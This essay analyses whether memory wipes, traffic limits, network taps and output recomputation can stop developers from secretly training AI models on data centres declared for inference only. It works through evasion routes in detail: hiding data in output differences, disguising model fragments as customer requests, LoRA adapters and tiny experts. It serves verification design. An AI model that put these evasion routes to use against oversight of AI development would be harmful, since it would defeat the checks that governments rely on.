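A prover could also train a model in secret elsewhere and use the declared machines only to help. Much current training is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that scored well. Making the attempts is a form of inference, so machines declared for inference can do it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a prover with about 5 per cent of its computing power in secret data centres. The secret machines update the model, and the declared machines, with the other 95 per cent, generate the attempts.

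This scheme needs traffic in both directions, and the attempts must get past any checks the verifier makes on outputs to reach the secret machines. According to the essay, current prototypes of these checks would let about 1 per cent of the output pass unexplained. That may be enough for the scheme to work, since many attempts are of little use for training and the prover can send only the most useful ones.

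The declared machines also need the latest version of the secret model. Wipes target this need by forcing the prover to reload the model through the limited link each time. Reinforcement learning usually updates the model every few minutes, but according to the essay, updates every few hours would probably work nearly as well. To shorten the loading time, the prover could divide the model into *experts*, smaller models that each handle part of the work. The essay cites research on a model divided into 32 independent experts. If a 100 GB model were divided this way, each expert would be about 3 GB.

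### How short the interval has to be

The time to load a model is its size divided by the speed of the link. For one 3 GB expert at 100 KB/s, this gives

3 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 10⁵ bytes per second = 30,000 seconds ≈ 8.3 hours

A trillion-parameter update at one byte each, over a faster link of 10 MB/s, takes

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

The next table gives loading times for other sizes and speeds.

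| What the prover loads | At 100 KB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 10 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MB expert | 50 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 3 GB expert | 8.3 hours | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Trillion-parameter update, compressed to 10 GB | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| The same update at full size, 1 TB | 116 days | 12 days | 28 hours |

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping every few minutes. Wiping every eight hours would be enough to stop a 3 GB expert from loading at 100 KB/s, but the prover might manage with much smaller experts, which load faster. With a wipe every minute, an expert would have to be at most about 5 MB to load in time.

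At 10 MB/s, a full-size trillion-parameter update takes more than a day to load, so wiping once a day is often enough. An update compressed a hundredfold would load in 17 minutes, leaving the prover almost the whole day to use the machine before the next wipe. A daily wipe at 10 MB/s therefore works only if the prover can't compress its updates.

A slower link would help more than frequent wipes, but customers' requests and answers also have to pass through it. The essay bases its 100 KB/s limit on Google's traffic in late 2025, when Google had about 3 million H100-equivalents and processed 480 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a month. That is about 6,000 tokens a second for each rack of 100, or 20 KB/s. This average includes any chips that were idle or doing other work, so a busy rack would need more, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate of 1.4 MB/s is fourteen times the proposed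 limit.

### Working time lost

samdorey's scaled-up estimate for wiping a tray without its disks is 43 minutes. The table compares it with a 10-minute wipe, roughly the time needed to stream random data into all of a rack's HBM and DRAM over one 400 Gb/s link. The last two columns show the most that a prover could load in the whole interval.

| Time from one wipe to the next | Lost to a 43-minute wipe | Lost to a 10-minute wipe | Most data loaded at 100 KB/s | Most data loaded at 10 MB/s |
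|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 0.7% | 8.6 GB | 864 GB |
| 8 hours | 9% | 2% | 2.9 GB | 288 GB |
| 1 hour | 72% | 17% | 360 MB | 36 GB |
| 5 minutes | not possible | not possible | 30 MB | 3 GB |

A daily wipe takes up about 3 per cent of working time, equivalent to switching off 30 of an operator's 1,000 racks. Three wipes a day might still be acceptable under a serious agreement. Wiping every few minutes is not feasible, because each wipe takes many times longer than that. Even with the untested design in which the verifier's own servers fill a rack in about 50 seconds, wiping every five minutes would take up a sixth of the time, plus the time to restart.

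All these figures assume that the trays have no disks. samdorey estimates that wiping a tray with disks would take over 24 hours, so daily wipes would leave no time for work, though streaming to faster disks would shorten the wipe.

Wipes also interrupt customers. An inference server keeps intermediate results for each conversation so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every reply. A wipe destroys these results, so the server has to recompute them when the customer returns. An operator could keep the service running by wiping one group of racks at a time, as long as the links between groups are slow enough to limit how much hidden data could escape the wipe. During a 43-minute wipe, a 10 MB/s link could move 26 GB to a neighbouring group, while a 100 KB/s link could move about 260 MB.

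### Reloading only approved weights

After each wipe, the machine must reload its approved model. Under a 1 MB/s limit, loading a 1 TB model would take about 12 days, so the limit that stops secret models from loading would also stop approved ones. In a much smaller test, Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that loading an ordinary model onto the GPUs exceeded their 1 MB/s limit.

They suggest counting traffic over a longer period, allowing occasional bursts, or sending weights through a server that the verifier trusts. The first two would be risky alongside wipes, because a prover could use the allowance to load a secret model. In the third, the prover sends the model file to the trusted server, which checks that the agreement allows it before forwarding it to the rack at full speed. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* likewise proposes sending approved models through a fast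 channel that doesn't count towards the traffic limit.

The server could check this by hashing the file and comparing the result with a list of approved hashes. The list needn't reveal any weights, but the server handles them, and a prover would worry that a rival's server might leak them. Cankaya addresses the same problem with other equipment supplied by the verifier by keeping it inside the prover's building and letting the prover see, check and re-send everything that leaves it. A server whose only output is "approved" or "not approved" would suit this arrangement well.

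The fast channel should also be one-way, so that the prover can't use it to send out training results. The verifier has to control how often the list changes. A developer who could get a new version approved every day could continue training by loading the previous day's progress through the fast channel as an approved model.

Reloading a model onto one rack adds only seconds to a wipe, because the model has to reach the rack only once and the rack's internal links can copy it to the GPUs that need it. If 100 racks finish their wipes together and share one 400 Gb/s link, the last rack waits 33 minutes for a 1 TB model, so it makes sense to stagger the wipes. If restarting each tray took another 10 minutes, a daily wipe would take up 3.7 per cent of working time instead of 3 per cent.

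### If every output is checked, does memory matter?

Cankaya's plan relies mainly on *network taps*, devices that record the traffic into and out of a group of machines. The taps send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, and the prover keeps the traffic itself. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. Isolated computers inside the prover's building then rerun the declared model on the matching recorded inputs and check that it produces the recorded outputs.

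This raises the objection that wiping is unnecessary. If every output matches an approved model, a secret model could run in the rack's memory but none of its results could leave, so the verifier would have stopped the hidden training without any wipes.

The objection would succeed if the checks were perfect, but the same model can give slightly different outputs on repeated runs unless the operator controls how the hardware orders its arithmetic, and a prover can hide data in the differences. Cankaya argues that this ambiguity disappears if the prover records the details an auditor needs to repeat each job. But the verifier checks only a sample, so it could still miss a few false records, just as memory challenges can miss a little hidden data.

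Data can also leak through radio signals or power cables, which the taps don't monitor. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that a leak of a few kilobits per second is useless for ordinary training across many machines. It calls such a leak "borderline useless" for secretly spreading an inference job over many machines, especially if the verifier also requires periodic wipes.

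Repeated wipes stop small leaks from adding up. If 1 KB/s of data gets into a rack unnoticed, the prover can accumulate 32 GB there in a year. With daily wipes, it can accumulate at most 86 MB.

Inputs are probably a bigger weakness than leaks. Recomputing outputs shows that they follow from the inputs, but not that the inputs came from real customers. A prover could disguise parts of a secret model as customers' requests, let the approved model answer them, and pass every check while the rack assembled the secret model in spare memory. The prover could use all of the permitted traffic this way, which at 100 KB/s is more than 3 TB a year. A daily wipe would limit the amount that could accumulate to 8.6 GB.

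Wiping does little to stop data from leaving the rack. A secret model already there can keep sending out a few results at a time until the next wipe, so the verifier still needs the taps and the recomputation. Wipes also cannot detect someone using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to catch.

### How much weight the proposals put on wipes

Cankaya treats memory challenges as an optional addition to the taps. The taps record what passes through the cables, and the challenges add separate evidence by testing what a machine holds at a given moment. But the challenges may require a probe beside every server, while one tap can monitor a whole group of machines.

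*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives wipes a larger role. It names three measures and argues that any one of them would probably make training with today's methods impractical:

- wiping memory every few minutes;
- recomputing outputs so precisely that less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic could carry hidden data, a hundred times better than current prototypes;
- proving that declared work accounts for more than 95 per cent of the machines' computation or memory.

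The essay calls the wipes "maybe impractical", mainly because they must leave so little memory unwiped. The 43-minute estimate adds a second reason, since it rules out the proposed interval even if the wipe covers every byte.

The third measure would serve much the same purpose without stopping the machine. The verifier reruns a sample of the declared work, estimates how much computing power or memory it needed, and compares this with what the machine has. If almost nothing is left over, the machine has no room for secret work. The essay sets the threshold at 95 per cent of capacity because a prover with 5 per cent of its computing power in secret data centres gains little from secretly using another 5 per cent.

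A reader's comment on the essay suggests checking that the approved weights are in GPU memory, since they might leave too little room for training. In a GB200 rack, though, a 1 TB model fills only about 7 per cent of the HBM. The rest would normally hold customers' conversations. The verifier can't predict their contents, so any check that covers them has to rely on recomputation.

Plan A is the most ambitious proposal that includes wipes. The AI Futures Project recommends it in *AI 2040*, which describes a scenario where the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The forecasting team led by Daniel Kokotajlo released the plan in July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Its suggestions for further work include "inference-only retrofit capacity", the ability to convert existing data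 centres so that they can run models but not train them. Parts of this work are under way, but the project thinks much more is needed.

*Fides*, an open-source program for testing Plan A's verification ideas, lists 17 pieces of engineering work behind the plan, including traffic limits, recomputation, memory wipes and a path from a bank of storage to the machines that run the models. The storage path suggests keeping the disks apart from the GPUs. According to *Fides*, Amodo Design, the company behind the 43-minute estimate, reviewed all 17 and rated memory wipes "uncertain". The grades *Fides* reports add up to 18 rather than 17, so its account needs checking against Amodo's own report. *Fides* simulates a wipe in software, so it can't show how long one takes on real GPUs.

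### Models small enough to reload between wipes

Even wipes every few minutes might fail against a prover that splits its model into small enough parts. For each part to load over a 100 KB/s link within a minute, a 100 GB model would have to be split into about 20,000 independent experts of 5 MB each. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* mentions no research that has done this while maintaining the model's performance, and expresses doubt that it is possible. But the essay finds no strong reason why experts of 10 MB couldn't work. At 100 KB/s, such an expert would load in 100 seconds and could run for the remaining 200 seconds of a five-minute interval.

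If each rack has time to load only one 5 MB expert, the scheme would also need 20,000 racks to run all 20,000 experts, or about 2 million H100-equivalents at 100 per rack. Only the largest operators have that many. A prover with fewer racks could run only some of the experts at a time, so it would train only part of its model.

A prover may have an easier option, because the verifier allows an approved model to reload at full speed after every wipe. The prover could leave that model's weights unchanged and train a small set of extra numbers that change how it behaves. The best-known method of this kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a large model, the extra numbers often take up tens or hundreds of megabytes. A 100 MB set would load in 17 minutes at 100 KB/s, or in 10 seconds at 10 MB/s. The prover wouldn't need to divide the model, and wiping every day or every eight hours wouldn't stop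 this method.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin name LoRA and reinforcement learning as methods that might defeat traffic limits, but leave them for future work. No one appears to have tested either method against traffic limits and wipes together. A researcher could test reinforcement learning by using it to train an openly available model on machines that lose their memory every few hours and receive updates at no more than 100 KB/s. The researcher could then compare the model's improvement with that from an unrestricted run. If the restricted model improved nearly as much, wipes several times a day would be of little use against this kind of training.

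Any protection may also be temporary. The essay's guess is that developers would need at least a year to get around its three measures, if they can at all. The guess does not cover a period in which AI systems do much of the research themselves, because they might find new training methods much faster.
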